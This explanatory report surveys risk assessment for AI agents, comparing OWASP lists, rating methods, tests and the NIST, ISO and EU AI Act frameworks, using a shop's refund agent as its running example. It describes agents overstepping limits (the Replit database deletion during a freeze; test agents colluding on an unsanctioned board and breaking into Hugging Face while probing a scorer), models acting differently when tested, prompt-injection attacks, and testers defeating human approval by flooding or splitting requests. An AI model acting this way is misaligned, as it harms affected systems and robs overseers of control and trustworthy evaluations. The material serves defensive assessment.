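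Human approval could in principle interrupt all four mechanisms, and it lowered the refund agent's score in several methods. However, Microsoft's testers bypassed it more consistently than any other control. They sent so many approval requests that people stopped reading them, exploited systems that asked for approval only some of the time, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. Microsoft recommends fixed rules for when to ask for approval, and requests that describe the actual tool calls instead of repeating the agent's description. An employee who sees only "refund for a damaged item" from the agent has little basis for refusing.

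### How much presupposes an attacker

The table sorts the OWASP Top 10 by cause, based on the descriptions by Sotiropoulos and colleagues and the one-line definitions in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. OWASP did not organise the entries this way, so the causes are a matter of interpretation.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes what the agent pursues | Attacker |
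| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Attacker, error, the agent's own pursuit of its goal |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent reuses, extends or leaks access it inherited | Attacker, error |
| ASI04 Supply chain vulnerabilities | A compromised tool, prompt or plugin changes the agent's behaviour | Attacker |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent runs unsafe code without isolation or review | Attacker, error |
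| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Poisoned memory influences later behaviour | Attacker |
| ASI07 Insecure communication between agents | Unprotected messages let someone pose as an agent | Attacker |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | An error in one agent spreads to others | Attacker, error, faulty tool |
| ASI09 Exploitation of human trust | A convincing explanation leads people to approve something harmful | Attacker, error |
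| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent acts outside its intended scope | Attacker, the agent's own pursuit of its goal |

Six of the ten entries can begin without an attacker, but that count depends on how the entries are worded. Sotiropoulos and colleagues attribute ASI09 to confident, polished explanations, which an honest but mistaken agent could also produce. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* instead describes attackers exploiting people's trust, and it attributes unsafe code under ASI05 to crafted prompts or poisoned inputs. An assessor who read only the guide would have less reason to look for honest mistakes. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against attackers, which may explain the emphasis.

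Definitions of ASI10 (rogue agents) vary the most. Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate it with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. The software company Auth0 defines rogue agents as compromised agents, while Snyk's developer course *Rogue agents* defines them as malicious or compromised. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* takes a sensible middle position, in which a compromise can start the problem but the agent's later behaviour defines it.

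The AIVSS list leans further towards attacks. Going by their main descriptions, six of its ten risks are attacks or compromises: access control violations, cascading failures, multi-agent exploitation, memory manipulation, supply chain risk and goal manipulation. The other four (tool misuse, impersonation, critical systems and untraceability) could also cover accidents. The detailed entries are broader than the main descriptions. For instance, OWASP's entry on cascading failures includes agents that each follow safe instructions but cause harm together.

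OWASP's examples narrow the focus again, because only one of its eleven tool misuse scenarios clearly has no attacker. In that scenario, a trading agent misreads a prompt, makes risky trades and ignores commands to stop, so staff have to disconnect it from the network. The cache scenario could happen with or without an attacker.

Six of Microsoft's seven additions require an attacker. The seventh, disclosure of how an agent is built, matters mainly because it helps attackers. This focus is unsurprising because Microsoft derived the additions from the work of a team that attacks systems. That team would be unlikely to discover that an agent makes a serious mistake once in every thousand ordinary tasks.

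Faulty tools get the least attention. GovTech ARC treats tool malfunction as one of its three failure modes, but the Top 10 has no entry for a tool that breaks. Suppose the payment provider wrongly reports that a refund has failed, and the refund agent pays again. Nobody has compromised the provider, so ASI04 doesn't apply. The AIVSS list includes agents that misinterpret a tool's output under tool misuse, but here the agent understood the message correctly. An assessor using either list would need to add the double refund from their own experience.

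### The Replit deletion

In 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes the deletion among the incidents behind the list, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it as their example of a rogue agent. Auth0's definition of a rogue agent requires a compromise, so it would exclude OWASP's example, because no attacker had taken control of the agent.

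The rogue agent entry is also a poor starting point for preventing such a deletion, because it directs attention to the agent's character. ASI02 would have led an assessor to ask which tools can destroy data, and ASI03 to ask what the agent's credentials can reach. The best match is the entry on insecure interaction with critical systems in OWASP's AIVSS list, which describes agents that bypass normal procedures and execute commands on live systems without validation or a way to reverse them.

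An assessor who followed OWASP's crosswalk from ASI10 would not reach this description. The crosswalk leads first to access control violations, which OWASP defines as an attacker's exploitation of the permission system, and then to untraceability and goal manipulation. OWASP maps ASI10 this way because it considers a rogue agent a condition that emerges when several controls fail, not a vulnerability in itself. This makes sense for a scoring system, because a missing control is easier to score than a tendency to misbehave, but the mapping leaves out the control that mattered most at Replit.

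None of the entries covers a prohibition that exists only as an instruction. The deletion at Replit went through, so the freeze cannot have removed the agent's technical ability to delete. The closest AIVSS item covers actions that an agent may take only in certain situations, but the danger it describes is an attacker faking the situation, and the Replit deletion did not require that. An assessor can usefully ask, for each rule an agent has been given, what would happen if the agent ignored it.

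### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. There was no human attacker. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the incident, and METR, which evaluates AI models, published its own *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

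METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the test answers.

Rogue agents is the Top 10 entry that fits best, particularly in PointGuard AI's version, which includes collusion. ASI07 also covers messages between agents, but it would have led an assessor to check whether the messages were authenticated and protected from tampering. That was the wrong check for OpenAI, where the agents were not supposed to exchange messages at all and stronger authentication would only have made the unsanctioned board more reliable. Microsoft's entry on false claims of authority has a similar limit, because it assumes that a compromised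 agent deceives another agent.

The AIVSS list contains two closer matches, but an assessor who read only the titles of its ten risks would miss both. Harm from agents that work together appears under cascading failures. Hidden or unlogged communication between agents appears under access control, where OWASP is concerned that privileges might pass from one setting to another. Hammond and colleagues' category of collusion is easier to find and describes the event well, since the agents cooperated in an evaluation designed on the assumption that they would work alone.

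Untraceability also applies to this attack, which took place from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not establish until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. An assessor might have exposed this weakness beforehand by asking how quickly OpenAI could trace an action on someone else's system to one of its agents.

None of these catalogues has an entry for two conditions behind the break-in. The first is an untested assumption that agents are isolated. An assessor might have treated each of the 1,200 agents as a separate system with a small blast radius, although they could act as a group. The second is that the damage happened during an evaluation. MAESTRO has a layer for evaluation, but the risks that OWASP matches to it are failures to observe or contain what an agent does elsewhere. Assessors usually treat testing as the safe stage before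 deployment, but the break-in harmed Hugging Face even though the agents were only being tested. An evaluation of agents that might reach outside systems therefore needs its own risk assessment.

### Excessive agency

OWASP also maintains an older Top 10 for language model applications in general. One of its entries, excessive agency, covers applications that have more tools, credentials or access than they should. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this entry rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition, while improper handling of a model's output fell from fifth to tenth.

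The 2026 edition is the first to use recorded incidents. The 6,639 incidents determine a quarter of the ranking, and practitioners' opinions determine the rest. Excessive agency therefore rose because it now has more weight in the opinions and incident records combined, but the ranking doesn't measure how much more often it causes harm. Steve Wilson, who co-led the list, argues that the hardest problems now lie outside the model. Constantin points out that he is also an executive at a security company. Wilson's remedies include read-only tools, requests that run under the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

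Excessive agency is a condition of the system, so an assessor can look for it without first deciding whether harm would come from an attacker, an error or the agent's own pursuit of its goal. At Replit, an assessor looking for it would have asked why the agent could delete live data during a freeze. At OpenAI, an assessor would have asked what agents under test could reach, though probably not whether they could reach each other. In the refund agent's case, an assessor would find that the payment key allows far more than the agent's refunds require.

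## How reliable are the ratings, and what does testing add?

A catalogue of failures helps an assessor decide where to look, but the assessor must still judge, for example, whether an agent's autonomy deserves a 2 or a 3. Before relying on a rating, an organisation would want to know whether another assessor with the same information would reach the same result (reliability), and whether agents with higher ratings cause more harm (validity). A method can be reliable without being valid. If assessors put every agent in Tier 3, they would agree perfectly, but their ratings would not show which agents are more dangerous.

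### What the methods' authors offer as evidence

The documents that introduce TrustX ARC, GovTech ARC, AURA and AIVSS report no test of either property. They offer arguments, examples and, in one case, a survey.

Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation of TrustX ARC. They expect detailed rubrics to reduce the problem but accept that assessors who interpret a rubric differently will get different results. The paper's own scores for the transaction agent contradict its rubric, which shows how easily this can happen. Liu and colleagues also call a rating a static snapshot that can miss changes over an agent's life. Reassessing the agent after each significant change helps only if someone notices the change. The paper's seven examples are typical profiles rather than real systems, so nobody can check later whether the Tier 3 agents did more harm than the Tier 2 agents.

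GovTech ARC has better evidence that the failures in its risk register can happen, because it draws on real cases and academic studies. That evidence doesn't show that an assessor is right to give a failure an impact of 4, or that the recommended controls work. Khoo and colleagues leave validating the risks and controls to future work.

Satta Chiris and Mishra observe that the field lacks an empirically validated framework for assessing agents in operation, but their only evidence for AURA is the sign-up case. They expect ablation studies to guide later changes to the method's parameters. These studies remove one part of a system at a time to see what it contributes.

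Only AIVSS has a survey, which ranked its ten core risks. OWASP calls the ranking an external validation signal. That is generous, because the respondents had contributed to the project, OWASP doesn't say how many there were, and they ranked categories of risk without scoring any agent or flaw. The average ratings fall in a narrow range, which OWASP takes as a sign that the ten risks are closely connected, but disagreement among respondents could produce the same pattern. If half of them ranked a risk first and half ranked it last, its average would be in the middle. OWASP doesn't report how much individual answers varied.

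The survey gives little support to the scores. OWASP reports the results by sorting the ten risks into five groups. The rank correlation between these groups and the AIVSS scores of OWASP's ten worked examples is about 0.03, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Goal manipulation accounts for much of the mismatch, because contributors placed it in the top three but its example has the lowest score. Each score is for one specific scenario, so a close match was never certain, but a ranking unrelated to the scores can't validate them.

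### How far assessors agree

Evidence on whether assessors agree has to come from similar instruments. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) rates security controls in AI systems from 0 to 3, with a written definition for each level and a specified place to look for evidence. Two assessors scored 30 controls. They gave the same score on 18, differed by one level on 11, and differed by more than one level on the remaining control. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how much credit a near miss received.

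This is fair agreement, but it falls short of the paper's claim that the evidence determines the scores and leaves little to the assessor's discretion. Disagreement over whether a single core defence scores 0 or 1 can also change the final result, because the method treats an attack as most feasible if any core defence scores 0. A formal check confirms that the rules handle every possible set of scores consistently, but it doesn't test whether the assessor gave the right scores.

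For agents, the closest evidence comes from *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), which rates engineering maturity rather than risk. It places a released version of an agent on one of eight levels, from 0 to 7 stripes, according to how well its developers have built in safeguards such as limits on long runs and approval for consequential actions. Language models rated 40 such capabilities in 30 public agent repositories, and fixed rules turned the ratings into levels. The results stayed the same in 27 of 30 cases when the models rated the same evidence again, but in only 11 of 22 when the evidence shown to them changed.

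The first figure is less impressive than it looks because most of the agents had similar results. Seventeen got one stripe, one got two, and the other twelve had no definite level because the judges had not seen the necessary files. The second figure should concern human assessors too. At PocketOS, an assessor who had not seen the stray token would have rated the system as much safer than one who had. A useful assessment therefore lists the files, credentials and settings the assessor examined, so a second assessor can start from the same evidence.

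People also disagree with their own earlier ratings. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 users of CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws that AIVSS builds on. Users applied some of its metrics inconsistently, even to common types of flaw. When 59 participants rated the same flaws again in a follow-up survey, 68% of them gave different severity ratings. Most users knew about such problems and still found CVSS useful. The study covered an earlier version of CVSS than AIVSS requires, so the exact figures may not apply to AIVSS. But AIVSS adds ten more judgements to the CVSS score, and users could rate any of these inconsistently too.

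How much an assessor's mistake matters depends on how a method combines the judgements. TrustX ARC uses the highest score, so one mistake can change an agent's tier. Suppose an agent deserves a 2 on all twelve dimensions, and an assessor has an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each. The chance of at least one wrong 3, which would put the agent in Tier 3, is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. Two assessors would therefore disagree about its tier about half the time. The refund agent's tier is much more stable, because an assessor would have to underrate all five of its scores of 3 and its L5 autonomy level to reach a lower tier.

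AIVSS adds up its factors, so errors in opposite directions cancel, but small errors can still change the severity rating when a score is near the boundary of a band. The refund agent's hidden-instructions flaw scored 7.4, or High, with a factor sum of 4.5. An assessor who marked two of the ten factors half a point lower would get 5.3 + 4.7 × 0.35 × 0.97 = 6.9, or Medium.

An organisation can find out how serious the problem is by having two people rate the same agent separately and then compare their scores. Where people disagree about impact, *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* recommends recording a range and reporting the upper end. The shop could likewise report a score of 6.9 to 7.4 and then discuss the two factors in dispute.

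### When a smaller risk gets the higher rating

Even if raters agreed perfectly, their ratings could be wrong, because the scales can rank risks in the wrong order. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows this for matrices that combine likelihood and impact grades.

The shop could run into the problem when using GovTech's impact scale, on which a loss from 10,000 to 100,000 scores 3. GovTech grades likelihood by how easily an event could happen rather than by its probability, so this example assumes the shop scores a 20–40% chance of an event within a year as 3 and a 40–60% chance as 4. The two risks below are invented.

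| Risk | Chance per year | Loss in euros | Impact, likelihood | Product | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run of wrongful refunds | 41% | 11,000 | 3, 4 | 12 | 4,510 |
| A leak of customer data | 39% | 95,000 | 3, 3 | 9 | 37,050 |

The data leak is rated lower than the refunds, although its expected loss is about eight times as large. With the Researcher's thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, the shop would keep the refunds on its list and drop the leak. This error comes from the width of the bands, which give a loss of 11,000 the same grade as one of 95,000 but give two nearly equal probabilities different grades. Narrower bands would reduce the error, but assessors may be unable to make such fine distinctions.

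Cox showed that the problem is worst when frequent events are usually mild and severe events are rare. A matrix can then do worse than choosing at random. Agents seem to fit this pattern, because small mistakes may occur every week while a stolen payment key or a deleted database may never occur. Cox also concluded that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

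Rubrics for test results can have a similar flaw. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) rates an agent's tool calls from 0 (a severe outcome is likely) to 3 (there is almost no chance of a risky outcome). A score of 1 covers both calls that will likely cause mild harm and calls that could cause severe harm. An agent that often sends clumsy emails could therefore score the same as one that occasionally deletes a database.

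A coarse rating can still start a useful discussion when an organisation doesn't know the probabilities and losses it would need to calculate an expected loss. The rating becomes dangerous when the organisation uses it to rank different kinds of risk or to dismiss some risks without further thought.

Checking directly whether the ratings are valid would require a record of what rated agents did afterwards. That record would be hard to interpret because organisations put stricter controls on agents with high ratings. If the controls work, Tier 3 agents may cause fewer incidents than lower-rated Tier 2 agents, which would make accurate ratings look wrong. A fair study would have to compare agents under the same controls or count their failures in tests.

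CLEAR, one of the frameworks that Naik and colleagues review, comes closer to such a study. It combines measures of cost, speed, accuracy, policy compliance and reliability from test runs. Its combined score had a correlation of 0.83 with 15 company specialists' judgments of how ready the agents were for deployment, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. But the specialists could be wrong about harm, as any other assessor could.

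### A language model as the assessor

AURA relies on a language model to score risk, but Satta Chiris and Mishra warn that language models invent facts, reason poorly over several steps, handle uncertainty badly and can answer differently when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. They conclude that language models alone cannot provide reliable or accountable risk evaluation in most contexts, so they add human review and a memory of earlier scores.

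The memory makes ratings more consistent but not more accurate. If the model underrates the risk of a refund to an unverified sender, AURA reuses the low score for every exact match until someone corrects it. Human review may not catch the error, because AURA requests review mainly when risk is high, scores conflict or the memory contains few similar cases. If the model consistently gives a dangerous action a low score with high confidence, none of these conditions may be met. AURA allows the shop to avoid this by requiring review for certain actions whatever their score.

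Naik and colleagues review studies of language models as judges, which give mixed results. On some of ten annotation tasks, models agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other, but on others they agreed much less. Models' judgments of whether code was correct agreed only weakly with test results. When models compared two candidates, they often changed their verdict if the order was swapped. Agreement between several judges from one model family is therefore evidence of consistency, but the judges may all share the same mistake.

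AURA's scoring step could still be useful. The title of *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* suggests that a model may be able to identify an action as dangerous and still take it. Asking about the risk before each action gives the model a chance to use that ability. But if the scoring model reads the same hostile email as the refund agent, instructions in the email could also lead it to rate the refund as safe. The shop would be better protected if the scoring model received only the facts of the order and the proposed payment.

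### What behavioural tests add

Unlike a review of documents, testing measures how often an agent fails in a given situation. Naik and colleagues account for this difference in their levels. An agent can earn at most two stripes from its code and documentation, and its developers must demonstrate its safety behaviour in actual runs for it to earn more.

Three early sets of tests cover different causes of failure. One of them, ToolEmu, gives agents instructions that are often ambiguous, with no attacker involved. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ToolEmu, which uses a language model to imitate the tools so that researchers can study dangerous actions without touching real systems. Across 144 test cases with 36 tools, even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time according to the automatic evaluator. People who checked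 the failures ToolEmu found judged 68.8% of them realistic, so almost a third might not occur with real tools.

AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests prompt injection through the data an agent reads, with 97 ordinary tasks, such as handling email or bank payments, and 629 security test cases. AgentHarm (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2025) uses 110 tasks to test whether an agent obeys a user who openly asks for something harmful, such as fraud. The refund agent would need all three kinds of test, since it could misread an honest email, follow hidden instructions or agree to a customer's dishonest request.

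Fixed tests underestimate attackers who can keep trying. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition to attack 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts at prompt injection, and more than 60,000 of them (about 3%) led to policy violations, including unauthorised data access and illicit financial actions. Yet nearly all the agents violated most of the policies tested within 10 to 100 attempts. An agent's resistance also had little to do with its model's size or general capability, so an assessor cannot rate a successful attack as unlikely just because the model is capable.

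A low success rate per attempt can be misleading. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 50 emails has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). Limiting how many refund requests one customer can make would therefore lower the risk even if the model remained just as easy to fool.

Agents can also overstep without an attacker, and the measured rate again depends on what is counted. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. These occurred in 10 of the runs, so 8.2% of runs had a problem. For 122 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 14%. That is narrow enough to show that such actions are not extremely rare, but too wide to distinguish an agent with a 6% rate from one with a 10% rate. The rate also applies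 only to the tasks in those runs.

The shop could use its own tests to replace the guess that one hostile email in ten succeeds. Suppose it sends the agent 100 different hostile emails and none of them works. The true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. With 20 hostile emails a month, that would mean up to 0.6 wrongful refunds a month, or 120 euros, instead of the 400 euros estimated earlier. This estimate holds only if real attackers write emails like those in the test.

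### What tests leave out

Published tests cover some dangers much better than others. Khoo and colleagues point out that the security benchmarks don't help developers identify the full range of risks in their own application, and that tests of tool use omit risks unrelated to tools. Naik and colleagues searched the descriptions of 103 agent benchmarks for keywords and found only 8 that appeared to deal with authorisation, 11 with consequential actions and 3 with the security of an agent's memory. Keyword searches can miss relevant benchmarks, but all three topics are central to the rating methods. Naik and colleagues also cite a warning from an audit against treating a safety score as a stable property of an agent, since the score also depends on the test.

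Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use, with 1,000 samples from 61 datasets. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. The models were better at recognising tests of agents than tests of chatbots. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves better during it, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners report that some agents behave differently under evaluation. So a good test result is weaker evidence about deployment than a bad one, because a model that misbehaves when it may suspect a test is unlikely to be safer in deployment.

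The test environment can also lack what makes the agent dangerous. Developers could have run the PocketOS agent through thousands of coding tasks in a clean environment without seeing it delete a production database, because the stray token would not have been there. A review of the credentials the agent could access could have revealed the danger without any testing. The opposite problem occurred in the break-in at Hugging Face, where agents under test could reach systems that the evaluation was supposed to block.

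A review of permissions cannot show how often an agent will fail, but it limits the damage a failure can do, whatever the model does. Even if the shop's agent resisted every hostile email in a test, the payment key would still let a thief refund 300,000 euros of past orders. The shop could reduce that potential loss by replacing the key with one that the payment provider limits to 200 euros per refund and a fixed daily total. It could then check the limits by trying to exceed them.

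## What do general AI risk frameworks ask about an agent?

When the shop replaces the refund agent's payment key with a more limited one, somebody has to be responsible for that decision, record the reasons for it and check later that the limits still work. General AI risk frameworks deal mostly with duties like these, but the three best known apply them to different things. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), the NIST AI RMF covers how an organisation manages risk over the life of an AI system, ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation's management system, and the EU AI Act covers the AI system itself and the companies that supply or use it.

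### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. NIST intends the framework to be voluntary and to help any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, in any sector and for any use. There is no certificate for following it.

The framework names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be accurate and reliable, safe, and able to withstand attacks and faults. Its operator should be open about how it works and answer for what it does, and people should be able to understand its results. It should also protect privacy and treat people fairly, without harmful bias. Organisations work towards these characteristics through four functions, which they repeat over the system's life. The last column of the table lists questions to ask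 about the refund agent.

| Function | What the organisation does | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibility | Who approved the 200-euro limit, and who may raise it? |
| Map | Describes the context and the people affected | Whose data does the agent read, and who loses money if it makes a mistake? |
| Measure | Assesses likelihood and impact, with numbers where possible | How often does it pay a refund that isn't due? |
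| Manage | Chooses controls and monitors the results | Should an employee approve refunds to unverified senders? |

The framework describes outcomes and leaves each organisation to decide how to reach them, so another shop might ask different questions. It also has no scale for turning the answers into a tier or score. For the Measure function, the shop could use GovTech's impact scale, an AURA score or its own tests with hostile emails.

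The seven characteristics cover problems that a focus on wrongful payments would miss. For example, the agent might refuse valid claims more often when customers write in a second language. Neither a refund limit nor employee approval of each payment would reveal this, because both apply only to refunds that the agent tries to pay. To check for fairness, the shop would also have to review a sample of refusals.

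In July 2024, NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the four functions to systems that produce text, images or other content. The profile lists twelve risk areas and suggests more than 200 actions. According to Agent Certified, the areas include confabulation, data privacy, information security, the configuration of people and AI, and the integration of components from suppliers. Confabulation means confidently stating something false, such as a refund policy that doesn't exist. Hostile emails would come under information security. None of the twelve areas has permissions or autonomy in its name, so the shop would have to decide which area covers the payment key.

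A voluntary framework can have legal effect. Dhiman reports that Colorado's original AI Act recognised the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence. The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

As of August 2026, NIST was also revising the framework itself, according to the web page for *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). The page also notes that the White House, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

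It is less clear whether agents will get their own NIST profile. Dhiman, writing in mid-2026, attributes the proposals for one to community efforts. NIST has worked on agent security, and in November 2026 it opened a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems for comment (NIST, 2026). Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises a NIST safety playbook for leaving victims exposed.

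### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and processes through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The organisation plans these processes, carries them out, checks the results, makes improvements and then repeats the cycle. Companies that follow ISO/IEC 27001 for information security or ISO 9001 for quality will recognise this cycle, because all three standards have the same structure.

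The standard requires a risk assessment. It also requires an impact assessment for any AI system that could seriously affect individuals, groups or society. One annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, and another lists sources of risk, such as a model whose performance drifts over time. Adopting the standard is voluntary. An organisation that wants a certificate hires an accredited body to audit it. The certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

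Dhiman points out that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts and the law. An auditor would check that the shop has a procedure for assessing AI systems, that it followed the procedure for the refund agent, and that a named person accepted the remaining risk. In principle, a shop could pass with its overly broad payment key still in use, as long as it had assessed the key and accepted the possible loss according to its own rules. The certificate would be evidence that the shop manages AI risks systematically, not a safety rating for the refund agent.

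ISO/IEC 23894 is closer to a working method. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes it as providing techniques for identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating AI risks, in line with the general risk standard ISO 31000. For the payment key, the shop would first identify theft as a risk, then analyse how it could happen and the possible loss of 300,000 euros. It would then evaluate whether it is willing to bear that risk and, if not, treat it by replacing the key. The paper labels both ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 "certifiable", but it describes certification only for ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on risk management.

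### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law throughout the EU, and it also applies to companies elsewhere that place AI systems on the EU market. It entered into force in August 2024 and assigns duties according to a system's intended purpose:

- **Unacceptable risk:** The Act prohibits a short list of practices, such as social scoring.
- **High risk:** The strictest duties apply to AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, and to a list of separate uses. The listed areas include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement, migration, and essential services, which include assessing whether someone is creditworthy.
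- **Limited risk:** Systems such as chatbots must let people know that they are dealing with AI.
- **Minimal risk:** Systems such as spam filters have few or no duties.

The Act requires risk management throughout a high-risk system's life. Irigoyen and colleagues break this duty down into steps that include estimating the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, reducing risks through design, training users and testing the system. Other requirements cover data quality, technical documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The system must also pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, and its provider must continue to monitor it.

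The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most of the Act's remaining provisions were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU institutions agreed on amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. These amendments postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. They entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

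Issuing refunds for an online shop is not one of the listed uses, so the refund agent is probably not high-risk. But it corresponds with customers, who should be told that they are dealing with AI. If the shop built the agent itself, it would be both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Providers of general-purpose AI models have had separate duties since August 2025. These would normally fall on the company that supplies the agent's language model.

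Because the tier depends on the agent's purpose, a small change in its job can affect the tier more than a large change in what it can do. If the shop kept the same model, tools and credentials but had the agent decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that would be a high-risk use. Having the agent screen applicants for a job at the shop would also be high-risk, even if a manager made the final choice. But the shop could raise the refund limit from 200 to 20,000 euros without changing the tier.

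Dhiman notes that scholars criticise this approach as static because the tier depends mainly on a predefined list rather than on measured probability and severity. But the list has a practical advantage for the shop, because lawyers are more likely to agree on whether the agent assesses creditworthiness than assessors are to agree on whether its autonomy should score 2 or 3.

A company whose AI system falls in a low tier under the AI Act must still comply with other laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to be high-risk, and Irigoyen and colleagues give AI-driven profiling and automated decisions as examples. The refund agent reads names, addresses and orders, and decides on claims without an employee, so the shop would have to check whether it needs an assessment.

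### Two extensions written for agents

The first versions of all three frameworks came out before companies used agents widely. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked a risk management framework for agents fourth in cost-effectiveness, well above its rank in importance. This suggests that the experts see it as an improvement that would take comparatively few resources. Two documents from early 2026 are meant to meet the need for such a framework.

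The first is the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published in February 2026. It keeps NIST's four functions and adds guidance on agents. The centre cannot impose the profile's measures. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes many of them as mandatory, while Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) describes the same kinds of measures as recommendations.

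The second is Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from IMDA. The country's digital minister launched it at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published a revised version in May, after more than 60 companies had commented. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents they have built or bought, and the unit of assessment is a proposed use of an agent. Following it is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

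### Autonomy

The Berkeley profile defines six levels of autonomy. At L0, a person controls the agent directly. At L5, the user only observes, as at the top level of Feng and colleagues' scale. Controls should become stricter as autonomy rises, and PPC Land reports that agents at L4 and L5 need emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and permissions tied to their roles. The refund agent, at L5, has a log and an off switch, but its payment key would not meet the permissions requirement because it allows far more than the agent needs for its role.

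The profile also says that a company buying an agent should require the vendor to disclose the agent's autonomy level and should include safeguards for agents in the contract.

IMDA describes an agent's autonomy by two factors rather than a numbered level. The first is how much freedom the instructions leave the agent, which may have to follow a detailed procedure or may use its own judgement. The second is how closely people are involved, which ranges from approving every action to auditing the actions afterwards. These two factors describe the refund agent better than a single number does, because it follows a fairly fixed procedure but doesn't need anyone's approval. The shop could reduce the agent's autonomy further by having ordinary software set the order of the steps, which IMDA considers more robust than describing the order in a prompt.

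One of IMDA's case studies describes how MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, matches its review procedures to an agent's level of agency. MSD sorts its agents into five levels based on factors such as the actions and data they can access. Agents at low levels get a light review, those in the middle go through an AI impact assessment, and those at higher levels also go to the company's system architects and may need testing. MSD is building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and will not enable the higher levels until that software is in place. The case study doesn't report how well the process has worked.

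### Permissions and identity

Both documents recommend least privilege. PPC Land reports that the Berkeley profile applies it to tools as well as personal data, and calls for secure delegation between agents. Organisations should divide complex tasks so that a single compromised agent can do only limited damage.

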